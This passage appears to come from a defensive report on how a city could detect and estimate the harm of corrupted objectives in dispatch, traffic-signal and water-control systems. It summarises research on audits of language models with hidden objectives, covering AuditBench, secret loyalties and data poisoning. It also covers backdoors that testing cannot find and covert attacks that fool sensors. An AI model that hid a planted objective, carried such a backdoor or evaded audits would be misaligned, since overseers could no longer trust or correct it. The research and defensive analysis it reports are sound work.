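The deviation is the measurement minus its expected value, and b is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen threshold. Because the total never falls below zero, a run of fast days cannot offset a later delay.

Suppose the city updates the total once a day with the district's average response time, using an allowance of 0.5 minutes and a threshold of 1. Three ordinary days with deviations of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 leave the total at 0. Then an attacker adds a minute to the average, and the next three deviations are +0.9, +0.8 and +1.2. The total rises to 0.4, 0.7 and then 1.4, which triggers the alarm on the third day of the attack.

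With these settings, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every seven years if calls vary independently. With the half-minute of day-to-day variation included, it gives about one every two months, so the city would have to raise the threshold and wait longer for a real alarm.

The allowance determines which delays the test can find quickly. Operators commonly set it to half the shift they want to detect. A quarter-minute delay is smaller than the half-minute allowance, so the total tends to shrink back to zero. To catch that delay, the city could run a second total with an allowance of an eighth of a minute and a higher threshold. It could also run one with the signs reversed, which would catch a district whose response times had suddenly improved at somebody else's expense.

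### Detecting attacks from traffic flow

For traffic signals, the movement of vehicles is the equivalent of response times. *Machine Learning for Cyber-Attack Identification from Traffic Flows* (Zhou, Jacquet and colleagues, 2025) simulated the signals of Daytona Beach, Florida, to test whether traffic alone could reveal an attack. The simulated attack turned the lights at the busiest intersection all red or all green at random for an hour, while software collected traffic statistics every ten seconds.

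The best of six conventional methods classified 75.7 percent of cases correctly. A neural network that used ten seconds of data at a time reached 81.5 percent, although the paper's abstract gives 85. The most useful signs were the longest time vehicles stood still and the length of the jam.

An accuracy of 81.5 percent is too low for a city to act on each alarm. At one reading every ten seconds, an intersection produces 8,640 readings a day, so it would produce about 1,600 false alarms daily if the error rate were the same in normal traffic. The attack was also much cruder than a corrupted objective would probably be, and a real conflict monitor would have stopped the all-green signals. Zhou and colleagues call their evidence indirect and recommend combining it with direct monitoring of the equipment.

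Laszka and colleagues detected a much subtler attack, probably because their detector gathered evidence for longer. They simulated a four-way intersection where sensors counted vehicles on the incoming and outgoing lanes every 15 seconds. The detector learned the usual counts from a month of normal traffic, along with how counts from different sensors rose and fell together. It then calculated how likely the latest counts would be in normal traffic and raised an alarm if that likelihood fell below a threshold.

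The attack changed 4.4 percent of the signal schedule, or about four seconds in a 90-second cycle. The detector, which used 48 minutes of counts at a time, found the change in about an hour and raised no false alarms in a separate month of normal traffic. But vehicles in this simulation arrived at a constant average rate. Traffic on a real road varies with rush hours, school holidays and roadworks, so the same detector would need a higher tolerance there.

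#### Setting alarm thresholds against an attacker who knows them

A city with hundreds of detectors must decide how sensitive to make each one. Laszka and colleagues treat this as a game in three stages. The city sets the thresholds, the attacker chooses which signals to change while knowing those thresholds, and the city then retimes the signals it still controls. The city tries to minimise

loss = (extra congestion before detection × time to detection) + (extra congestion after detection × time to repair) + (number of false alarms × cost of investigating each).

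In tests on randomly generated road networks, setting a separate alarm threshold for each intersection produced a much lower loss than using the best single threshold for all of them. Separate thresholds caused slightly more false alarms but greatly reduced the damage from attacks. The tests assumed that the attacker could take over two intersections, that repairs took 20 minutes and that each false alarm added 10 units to the loss.

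The same reasoning suggests that a dispatch service should accept more false alarms in districts where a delay would do the most harm. Small attacks may still be harmful. Subtler attacks did less total damage before detection in the simulated intersection, but the dispatch figures above suggest that they can do more.

### Measurements from outside the system

Outcome tracking fails if the attacker can also edit the recorded outcomes. A dispatch system that records its own arrival times could subtract two minutes from each one in the affected district, and the average would look normal. The 2026 PLC intruders and Stuxnet both falsified what operators saw.

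To catch this, the city needs some measurements that reach it by another route. For dispatch, it could use the ambulances' location logs or the hospital's record of when patients arrived. For a traffic signal, someone can time the green lights with a stopwatch. For a water plant, staff can read a gauge on the tank by eye, or send a sample to a laboratory that enters its results in a separate system.

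These checks take staff time, so the city would normally do them on a sample. The sample can be small when the check compares two records of the same event. If the dispatch system records an ambulance's arrival at 10:02 and the ambulance's log records it at 10:04, that one call shows that something is wrong, although the cause might be a wrongly set clock. An innocent explanation would be hard to find for twenty such calls, all from one district and all with the same two-minute difference.

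The number of checks needed to detect a change depends on what the city measures. In the earlier restaurant example, someone lowered a district's violation rate from 30 percent to 20 by changing 20 of its 60 recorded violations to passes. The city could inspect randomly chosen restaurants there, but it would need about 330 visits to tell the two rates apart with the same error chances as before, which is more than the 200 inspections in the district's whole record. It could instead compare a random 30 of the 160 recorded passes with the inspectors' original paper reports, which would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one altered result.

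Random visits are still worth making because they provide evidence about places the model has stopped choosing. They can also reveal a false result that an inspector recorded, which would appear in the paper report too.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Nobody can list the right answers for a language model that sorts complaints or drafts decisions, and an attacker may have trained the model to conceal what it does. Researchers study this problem by planting an objective in a model and asking other people or AI systems to find it.

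In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with an objective that was hidden from them. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). An exercise with human teams is hard to repeat, because each team can do it only once before knowing the answer.

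AuditBench uses an AI investigator instead, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for one country's interests, and was further trained to deny it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

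| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing tool called Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal state, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second AI that wrote many openings for the model to complete as plain text | 58.0% |

Two of the additional tools made the investigator perform worse. The honesty tool led models to report faults they did not have, and the investigator followed those false leads. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. For models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained to deny it by the more effective method, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

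One planted behaviour resembles a corrupted targeting rule. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this. Another tool made the model write the user's side, and it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A city could test a complaint sorter the same way, by having it write complaints and checking whether one estate keeps appearing.

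The success rates might be higher today, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025. But ten guesses is generous, and the rates cover only models that had a hidden behaviour, so they do not show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an unmodified Qwen3-14B and found that only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. This may not much affect AuditBench's main results, which come from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

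#### Knowing what to look for

A narrow objective is harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to provoke it and behaved normally in nearly all the others.

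Auditors who did not know which politician was involved never detected the loyalty with any of five standard questioning techniques, even when they were told what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on one of the models, and most of the other techniques did worse.

A city can list the groups that somebody might want to favour or harm. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible beneficiary under each plausible condition and comparing the results. With 10 districts and 20 types of complaint, there are 200 combinations, so running 20 trials of each would take 4,000 runs. That is manageable for a sorter that handles one short text at a time, but this method would be far too slow for a general-purpose assistant with no obvious limit on whom it might favour.

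Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. In samples where one conversation in eight was poisoned, 5 of the 7 that an AI reviewer rated most suspicious were poisoned. In samples where about one in 32 was poisoned, 1 of the 3 rated most suspicious was. These counts are tiny, but a single confirmed poisoned conversation justifies an investigation. The city would need the supplier's training data, which is worth asking for in the contract.

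#### What access to the model's internals adds

Some auditing tools read the numbers that a model calculates on the way to its answer, which requires more access than many vendors give. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measured how much this access helps to detect lies in language models' replies. Its score is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal numbers. With access to one internal layer, they reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

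In AuditBench, by contrast, tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than the best questioning tools. The results may conflict because an AuditBench investigator has to work out what to ask, while a lie detector only judges a reply already chosen for it. The investigator often failed to turn the internal evidence into the right guess.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted hidden objectives in models, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert, and then looked for internal patterns that a set of reference models could not account for. The pattern for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, the researchers compared conversations that showed the objective with conversations that did not, and a city would first have to find conversations that showed it.

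### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger. The usual method, *trigger inversion*, searches for an input pattern that switches the model to different behaviour, and generally requires access to the model's parameters. Scanners have a mixed record, and two published detection methods failed on the backdoored self-driving car on the ring road.

Nusrat and Nusrat had Claude Opus 5.5 read the parameters of their small networks directly. It found the fault in all 15 networks with a suppressed rule or a shifted threshold, but in only one of the three with a hidden trigger. When it could send up to 150 test requests but not see the parameters, it again found one of the three triggers, in a different network.

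It was also poor at confirming that a network was healthy. Of five healthy networks, it cleared two, cleared another only tentatively when forced to answer, wrongly judged one to be unhealthy and never reached a verdict on the last. The main networks had only 433 parameters, whereas a language model has billions. An audit of this kind may find a fault, but a city should not rely on it to show that a system is healthy.

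Scanning becomes more promising after an attack. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that defenders can reconstruct any backdoor planted purely through the labels on training examples, if they have the model's full parameters and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. Training on the attacker's examples taught a model to recognise the trigger, so a defender with equally good examples can run the same process and learn to recognise it too.

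The proof does not cover an attacker who edits the parameters directly or controls the random numbers used in training. It also does not help find the first examples. A city would have a few if it had already traced suspicious green lights to particular cars, but not if it were testing a newly delivered controller.

### Changes that testing cannot find

Random testing will probably miss a rare trigger. One of Nusrat and Nusrat's triggers worked only on a particular kind of request with a treatment volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. At most one in 400 random requests would fall in that range, so a test of 150 random requests would have at most a 31 percent chance of including one that did. If 3,000 random tests all pass, the city can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such inputs goes wrong, but a rarer trigger could remain, and an attacker who knows it can use it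 at any time.

#### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot feasibly be found by testing a model's behavior. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company makes the model approve any application that contains a valid digital signature, which a customer can hide in minor details such as the last digits of the amount requested.

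Outsiders cannot forge the signature, so someone who can only send inputs to the model cannot find, in any practical amount of time, an input on which it differs from a version without the backdoor. Further training may not remove the backdoor.

That result covers any model, but only against testers who cannot look inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has all the parameters and training data. These backdoors work only for two simple types of model that start from random numbers. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

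*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to a class of deeper networks, where even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. The attacker gains less control, however. They can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, but they cannot choose any output they like.

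These proofs do not cover the consequences of using the backdoor. If someone used it to get faster ambulances for a few hundred calls a month, other callers would wait longer, and hospital records could show the effect. If they used it once a year, outcome tracking would almost certainly miss it, so prevention would be more reliable than detection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the training ran correctly. They also suggest adding random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger, but this works only if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input.

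#### Attacks invisible to the sensors

Similar limits apply to water plants and other physical processes. Suppose an intruder makes a pump raise a tank's level by an extra 10 centimetres an hour and subtracts the added height from the sensor's reading. After five hours, the screen shows 3 metres when the water is at 3.5. The controller and every alarm that relies on this sensor respond as if the level were normal. Control engineers call this a *covert attack*. Anand and colleagues note that it is provably undetectable if the attacker can alter both the commands and the readings and knows exactly how the plant, the controller and the detector behave.

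*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) gives the general condition for an attack to be undetectable: the plant could have produced the same readings without any attack, starting from a different state. The paper uses a model of a municipal water network to show that an attacker could steal water from a reservoir without being detected.

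They also showed that it is much harder for an attacker to hide from a monitor that compares readings over time than from one that judges each moment separately. For example, if a tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and takes in 50 cubic metres an hour more than it releases, its level should rise by half a metre an hour. A steady level reading would then be suspicious, even if that reading and both flow readings each looked normal.

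An operator could also use a test signal, briefly changing the pump speed at a random time and checking that the readings respond. This exposes an attacker who is replaying old recordings, as Stuxnet did, but not a well-informed covert attacker. In the example, the sensor would register the operator's change as usual, and the attacker would subtract only the 10 centimetres an hour caused by the attack.

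Real attackers rarely have such complete knowledge. If the intruder misjudged the tank's area by 5 percent, the displayed level would drift by about half a centimetre an hour, and a CUSUM test might detect that within a day or two. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) notes that an attack designed to fool one type of detector may be visible to another, so it helps to run more than one. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes how to encode a control system's signals so that a covert attack shows up in the readings, even if the attacker knows the code's settings. The paper demonstrates the scheme on a simulated fighter aircraft, and a city with old PLCs might find it difficult to install.

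| What stays hidden | Assumptions behind the proof | What could still reveal or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A signature-based backdoor, from anyone limited to sending inputs | The attacker supplies the model; nobody can forge the signatures; the tester has realistic computing power | Outside records of outcomes, if the attacker uses it often; training that the city can verify |
| A backdoor in a simple random-feature model, even from someone with all the parameters | The attacker chooses the random numbers; certain mathematical problems are hard; the tester has realistic computing power | Random numbers supplied by the city; outside records of outcomes |
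| A backdoor in certain deeper networks, even from someone with unlimited computing power | The attacker chooses a fixed, random first layer; the later layers roughly preserve differences between inputs; inputs are whole numbers within a limited range | Random numbers supplied by the city; outside records of outcomes |
| A covert attack on a physical process | The process is linear, meaning that separate effects simply add up; the attacker knows it exactly and can alter both commands and readings | A gauge that the attacker cannot alter |

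Even a scale painted on the side of the tank would show the missing half metre to anyone who walked past, but it limits the damage only if somebody reads it often enough. At 10 centimetres an hour, the level could drift by up to 80 centimetres between readings taken eight hours apart, so the city should base the schedule on the tank's spare height.

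## Estimating the harm while the changed objective is in force

A city that finds a changed rule needs a rough idea of the damage, because a change that costs a few minutes a day does not justify the same response as one that costs lives. The basic estimate is

total harm = (harm per day × exposure interval) + harm that continues afterwards.

The exposure interval is the total time the city takes to detect the change, decide what to do, and remove the change. At Maroochy Shire, about half of the interval came after the engineers knew that a person was responsible.

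A single figure for harm per day can be misleading because nearly all the harm from the corrupted dispatch rule occurs on busy nights. A city with hourly records should add up the harm in each hour instead of multiplying a daily average by the number of days.

### Why a smaller change can do more harm

In the dispatch example, response times reveal a one-minute average delay in about three days and a quarter-minute delay in about 49. Suppose the city then needs 2.5 days to decide and remove the change. The extra waiting adds up to

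- one-minute change: (3.06 + 2.5) days × 100 calls × 1 minute = 556 minutes
- quarter-minute change: (48.92 + 2.5) days × 100 calls × 0.25 minutes = 1,286 minutes.

The smaller change does more than twice as much harm. Halving the delay halves the harm per day but quadruples the time to detection, so the harm done before detection doubles.

| Average delay | Days to detect | Exposure interval in days | Total extra waiting |
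|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.8 | 3.3 | 654 minutes |
| 1 minute | 3.1 | 5.6 | 556 minutes |
| Half a minute | 12.2 | 14.7 | 737 minutes |
| Quarter of a minute | 48.9 | 51.4 | 1,286 minutes |

The two-minute change also does more harm than the one-minute change, because the city finds it within a day and most of its harm comes afterwards, while people are deciding and repairing. For an average delay of d minutes, the total harm is roughly 306 ÷ d + 250 × d, which is lowest at about 1.1 minutes.

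By the same formula, halving the time to decide and remove would save 125 of the 556 minutes for the one-minute change, but only 31 of the 1,286 for the quarter-minute change. For small changes, a city would therefore gain far more from improving detection than from speeding up the decision and removal.

These totals depend on how the city detects the change. Day-to-day variation in the district's average could extend the time to detection to 8 days for the larger change and 125 days for the smaller one, which would raise the totals to 1,050 and about 3,190 minutes. If the city instead replays live calls through the approved rule, it notices either change almost at once. The totals then fall to about 250 and 63 minutes, and the smaller change does less harm.

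The totals also count only the district's losses, although callers elsewhere get help sooner. The minutes those callers gain could cancel most of the minutes the district loses. But the approved rule put the district's calls first because they were more severe or had waited longer, so a minute lost there probably matters more than a minute gained elsewhere. The city should therefore report the minutes lost and the minutes gained separately.

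### When harm rises steeply with delay

The comparison above treats four 15-second delays as equal to one 60-second delay. That is wrong wherever a system can absorb a small error but not a large one. Suppose the water tank in the earlier example has 50 centimetres of spare height and staff check it every eight hours. If the water rises an extra 10 centimetres an hour, the tank can overflow after five hours, before the next check. If it rises an extra 5 centimetres an hour, it gains at most 40 centimetres between checks, and the tank does not overflow.

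In the dispatch example, a quarter-minute delay would take sixteen times as long to detect as a one-minute delay. If harm grows with the square of the delay, the shorter delay would do one-sixteenth as much harm per day, so both would do the same harm before detection, and the longer delay would do more during the repair. If harm grows more steeply than that, the shorter delay would do less harm both before detection and during the repair. If harm grows less steeply, the shorter delay would do more harm before detection.

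Some callers can face long delays even when the average delay is small. Suppose each change makes some callers wait two extra minutes and doesn't affect the rest. The change that adds one minute on average delays half the district's callers, and the change that adds a quarter-minute delays one in eight. By the time the city has removed them, the first has delayed 278 callers and the second 643. Because every delayed caller waits the same two extra minutes, the smaller change does more harm here however steeply harm rises with delay. The city therefore needs to look at individual callers' waits as well as the average.

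### What a minute of delay costs

Cardiac arrest is the emergency for which researchers have measured the cost of delay most often. *Timing is survival*, a 2026 model of ambulance response in four Norwegian municipalities, uses the formula

S(t) = S₀ × (1 − r)^(t − t₀),

where S₀ is the chance of survival at the usual response time t₀, t is the new response time, and r is the share of survival lost with each extra minute. The figures for Bergen imply that r is about 7 percent.

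The formula works only for fairly small changes. It predicts that reaching patients in Bergen ten minutes sooner would raise survival from 47.7 percent to 98.5 percent, which is not believable. The starting figure also looks high, since overall survival is below 10 percent in most Asian and European registries, according to *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*.

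That paper also cites large registries in Japan, Korea and Sweden, where each extra minute of response time cut the odds of surviving without serious brain damage by 10 to 15 percent. In its own data, however, patients who waited longer for medical contact were more likely to regain a heartbeat, perhaps because the two groups differed in other ways. A city that compares its own fast and slow calls could get a similarly misleading result, because dispatchers send crews fastest to the sickest people.

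Some direct evidence links slower emergency response to worse outcomes. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* reports that, in an Amsterdam registry of 3,723 patients, the first electric shock stopped the dangerous heart rhythm in 93 percent of cases when it came within six minutes of the emergency call and in 75 percent at longer delays. *Prehospital Care Post-Road-Crash*, a review, describes a study of more than 1,400 road accidents in Spain in which help arriving ten minutes sooner was associated with a one-third lower chance of death, or about 4 percent a minute if the reduction is spread evenly.

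In the dispatch example, suppose that one call in 100 is a cardiac arrest, that 10 percent of these patients normally survive, and that a corrupted rule delays every call equally. If each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by a relative 7 percent, the one-minute change would cause about 0.04 extra deaths over the 5.6 days it is in force, and the quarter-minute change about 0.09 over 51 days. The city would expect about one extra death from cardiac arrest for every 25 one-minute changes. It could not detect such a change by counting deaths in one district, and a month without an unusual death would not show that the rule was harmless.

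The rule in the example delays some calls more than others. Most cardiac arrests stay at the front of the queue, so the harm falls on people with less obvious emergencies, such as an older person who has fallen and cannot get up. Raising the weight on waiting from 0.5 to 1.5 is more dangerous, because a call of severity 4 then draws level with a new call of severity 10 after 4 minutes, rather than the 12 minutes it takes under the approved rule.

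### Deaths on marathon days

Road closures on the morning of a large marathon give a rough idea of how widespread congestion affects people who need a hospital. The study that Jena, one of its researchers, discussed with WBUR (2017) used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It followed 1,145 patients admitted with a heart attack or cardiac arrest on marathon dates in 11 cities from 2002 to 2012. The comparison group was 11,074 patients admitted on the same day of the week in the five weeks before and after.

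Within 30 days, 28.2 percent of the marathon-day patients had died, compared with 24.9 percent of the others, a difference of 3.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 6.0). Among the 1,145 marathon-day patients, that is about 38 extra deaths, with an interval of 8 to 69. The study covered roughly 108 race days, so the central estimate is about one extra death for every three race days.

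Ambulance trips from the scene to the hospital took 4.4 minutes longer than usual on race mornings. They were no slower in the evenings, after the roads had reopened, or in areas away from the course. The number of patients, their characteristics and their treatment were similar on race days and other days. Jena called the conclusion that delay caused the deaths "almost a diagnosis of exclusion", meaning the researchers reached it by ruling out the alternatives.

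Dividing 3.3 points by 4.4 minutes would probably overstate the harm from each minute of delay, because the 4.4 minutes covers only ambulances. A quarter of the patients drove themselves, and Wood reports in *Running a Risk* that Jena thought their delays were certainly longer.

A corrupted traffic objective could do similar harm to people who have nothing to do with the roads it affects. But a marathon lasts a day and the city announces it months ahead, so ambulance services can plan routes and drivers can stay away. They can't plan for a signal attack they don't know about. On the other hand, badly timed signals leave the roads open, and an ambulance can usually pass a red light if there is room. The marathon figures therefore support treating a few minutes of congestion as dangerous, but they don't give a death rate for a signal attack.

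### Ransomware and hospitals

Ransomware attacks on hospitals provide the best measurements of a cyberattack's effect on emergency care, although they disable systems instead of changing their objectives. In May 2021, an attack cut off records and imaging at four San Diego hospitals that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two nearby hospitals that were not attacked.

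| Measure | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits | 6,114 | 7,039 | 6,704 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Hours per day that hospitals across the county turned ambulances away (combined median) | 27 | 47 | 31 |

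Brain scans did not slow under the strain, even though the two hospitals confirmed more than twice as many strokes during the attack as before it. The median time from arrival to scan was 18 minutes during the attack and 19 before. Staff seem to have prioritized the most urgent patients while others waited or gave up. A measure based only on the most urgent cases would have missed much of the effect.

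This was a before-and-after comparison without a control region, so seasonal changes may explain part of the difference. Dameff and colleagues also had no data from the two other large hospital systems nearby.

Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, looked at cardiac arrests in the same two hospitals over the same weeks. Among patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital, 4 of 10 survived with good brain function before the attack, 1 of 22 during it, and 5 of 12 afterwards. The drop is alarming, but the groups were so small that one more or one fewer survivor before the attack would have changed that rate from 40 percent to 50 or 30. The researchers lacked complete ambulance times, so they could not tell whether longer journeys, crowded wards or sicker patients were responsible. Both studies cover the same attack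 and the same two hospitals, so they are not independent findings.

#### Patients inside the attacked hospitals

*Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) uses Medicare records to study many attacks together. The database behind an earlier version of the paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals from 2016 to 2021.

The researchers compared the death rate of patients who were in a hospital when an attack began with that of patients who had left it in the previous five weeks. Patients who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, so the researchers measured the same gap at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted it. The share of patients who died in hospital rose by 1.27 percentage points from a base of 3.74 percent (a 34 percent increase) in the comparison with matched hospitals in the same state, and by 1.40 points from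 3.64 percent (a 38 percent increase) in the comparison with hospitals that criminals attacked later. Leaving out the two largest attacks reduced the estimates only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, though the first was then no longer statistically significant at the usual level.

The earlier version found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. This may mean that the attacks changed where or when some very ill patients died, as well as causing additional deaths. The estimates cover only patients with traditional Medicare insurance, so they leave out nearly everyone under 65.

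Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. They estimated a rise of 0.13 percentage points for hospitals in the same market, on a base of 4.0 percent, but the data are compatible with a rise of up to about 0.4 points. This is consistent with the San Diego cardiac arrest figures, because patients already in hospital do not depend on how long an ambulance takes.

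Duration probably matters as well. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted British hospitals for a much shorter time because someone stopped it within a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6 percent fewer admissions per day at infected hospitals but no difference in deaths, according to Dameff and colleagues. A small rise in deaths would have been hard to detect with only a week of data.

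The newest evidence is broader but harder to turn into a rate. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies from 13 countries and collects 316 reported harms, 184 of them from Reddit posts. It does not calculate an average effect because the studies measured incompatible things. Some staff wrote that their employers had discouraged them from reporting problems, so official incident counts may be too low. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes a project that began this year to measure the damage at rural and safety-net hospitals, which serve many of the patients with the fewest alternatives.

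#### What applies to a changed rule

Patients in attacked hospitals were at risk partly because clinicians had lost access to records, scans and monitors. A changed dispatch rule leaves all of these in place, so a city should not use a 34 percent rise in deaths as its estimate of daily harm. It is more relevant that people in San Diego waited longer at hospitals the attackers never entered. A city that examined only the attacked system would have missed these delays.

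The ransomware victims also knew on the first day that something was wrong. Clinicians in San Diego recalled that the disruption was worst in the first two weeks, before hospitals found ways to cope. A corrupted objective probably does much less harm each day because the service still runs, but the harm won't shrink over time because staff don't know they need to adapt.

### A failure that most customers could not see

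An Australian telephone outage comes closer to that situation, although it was an accident. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, the telephone company Optus and its contractor Nokia made mistakes during a firewall upgrade. RNZ (2025) reports that ordinary calls took another path through the network, but calls to the emergency number, triple zero, failed. Over almost 14 hours, 455 of 605 emergency calls did not connect, about one failed call every two minutes. James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that Optus had failed to act on early warning signs.

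The first estimate of the harm was far too low. Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* says that when Optus notified the Australian government that afternoon, it reported up to 10 affected calls. The count of deaths linked to the outage, however, has fallen. Information Age reports that the first count was four, Chisholm gave three, and James gives two. Counting failed calls is easier than proving that a faster response would have saved a particular person.

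A city should expect similar revisions. In the first hours it will know only about reported cases, which may be a small fraction of all cases, so it should estimate the total from the system's logs as soon as it can. It should also count the people affected separately from those seriously harmed.

### How the harm spreads

#### Congestion and busy crews

A corrupted traffic objective can delay ambulances even if the dispatch system is unaltered. Slower journeys also keep crews busy for longer, so later callers wait longer too. The traffic-signal simulations did not measure ambulance delays.

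A simple queueing model shows that this matters most when crews are already busy. Suppose a single crew spends an hour on each job and calls arrive at random. If congestion adds two minutes to every job, a crew that was busy half the time becomes busy 52 percent of the time, and the average wait for it rises by about 10 percent. A crew that was busy 90 percent of the time becomes busy 93 percent of the time, and the average wait rises by about half. With many crews the waits are much shorter, but in a heavily loaded service they grow by at least as large a proportion. An estimate based on a quiet week would therefore miss most of the increase in waiting times.

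#### One failure at many sites

McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients whom an attacked hospital could not treat. Nearby hospitals can do this only if the attack has not reached them too. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to millions of computers at once. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data.

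Most of the hospital services that Tully and colleagues tracked recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than 48 hours, partly because someone had to repair each computer by hand. The team inferred the outages by checking whether hospital systems responded over the internet, so they could not measure harm to patients.

Cities also share systems. In November 2026, a possible cyber incident took down a dispatch system used by several Vermont agencies, and dispatchers switched to backup procedures, according to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that an attack in Minnesota in the summer of 2026 affected thirty water systems and that, according to officials, water levels dropped sharply before backup systems started.

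If a vendor's corrupted rule reaches ten cities, multiplying one city's harm by ten may underestimate the total, because neighbours can no longer lend each other crews or beds. Some services have no equivalent nearby, even when only one site fails. In October 2026, a cyberattack forced New Mexico's only Level 1 trauma centre (the highest grade for treating severe injuries) to divert ambulances, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026). Distance makes this worse in rural areas. Straw and colleagues cite research in which the nearest hospital that had not been attacked was four to seven times farther away for rural hospitals than for urban ones.

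#### Staff who stop trusting good advice

After a city announces that its dispatch rule may be corrupt, dispatchers will start to overrule it, sometimes when its recommendations are correct. If they overrule 100 correct recommendations a day and each override adds half a minute of waiting on average, the total is 50 minutes a day, twice the 25 minutes that the quarter-minute change causes.

None of the hospital studies measured this kind of distrust, so the size of the effect is a guess. *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident*, a 2026 article by Pseftis for police commanders, lists confidence among the things an agency can lose while it is still answering calls. It also describes how, during a 2023 ransomware attack, Dallas used backup procedures that staff had already practised while the city checked about 1,900 police and fire devices before putting them back into service.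 If the city knows exactly which recommendations are in doubt, such as one district's scores, telling dispatchers would limit the damage because they could still trust the rest.

#### Crews in the wrong place

When the corrupted rule sends a crew to call B instead of call A, it also changes where that crew will be for the next half-hour. If B is across the city, a third caller who lives near A may wait longer, even though the attacker never altered that caller's score. A city that counts only the calls with altered scores will miss this delay. It can instead simulate the day's calls and crew movements under the approved rule, then compare every caller's response time under the two rules.

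### Harm that continues after the repair

Some harm continues after the exposure interval ends. During the four weeks of the attack in San Diego, 202 more patients left without being seen than before the attack. In the four weeks after the hospitals recovered, the number was still 102 higher than before the attack. If the attack caused all of that increase, about a third of the harm came after the repair, and an estimate covering only the exposure interval would have missed it.

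A dispatch queue should clear within hours, but a patient whose treatment came late may need care for years. If an inspection or benefits system selected the wrong people, its decisions can also keep harming them until the city corrects the errors.

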